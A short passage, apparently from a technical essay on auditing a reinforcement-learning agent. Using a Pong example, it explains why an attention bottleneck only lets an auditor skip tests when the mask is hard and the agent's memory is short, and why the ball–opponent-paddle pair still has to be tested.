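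The auditor can skip tests only after checking the bottleneck. If it is a soft mask that only dims parts of the image, or if the agent's memory holds many earlier frames, the auditor may be able to exclude very little. The bottleneck also doesn't reduce the work of the remaining tests. One of the three pairs left in Pong is the ball and the opponent's paddle, which the auditor has to separate in the game whether or not the agent has an attention map.
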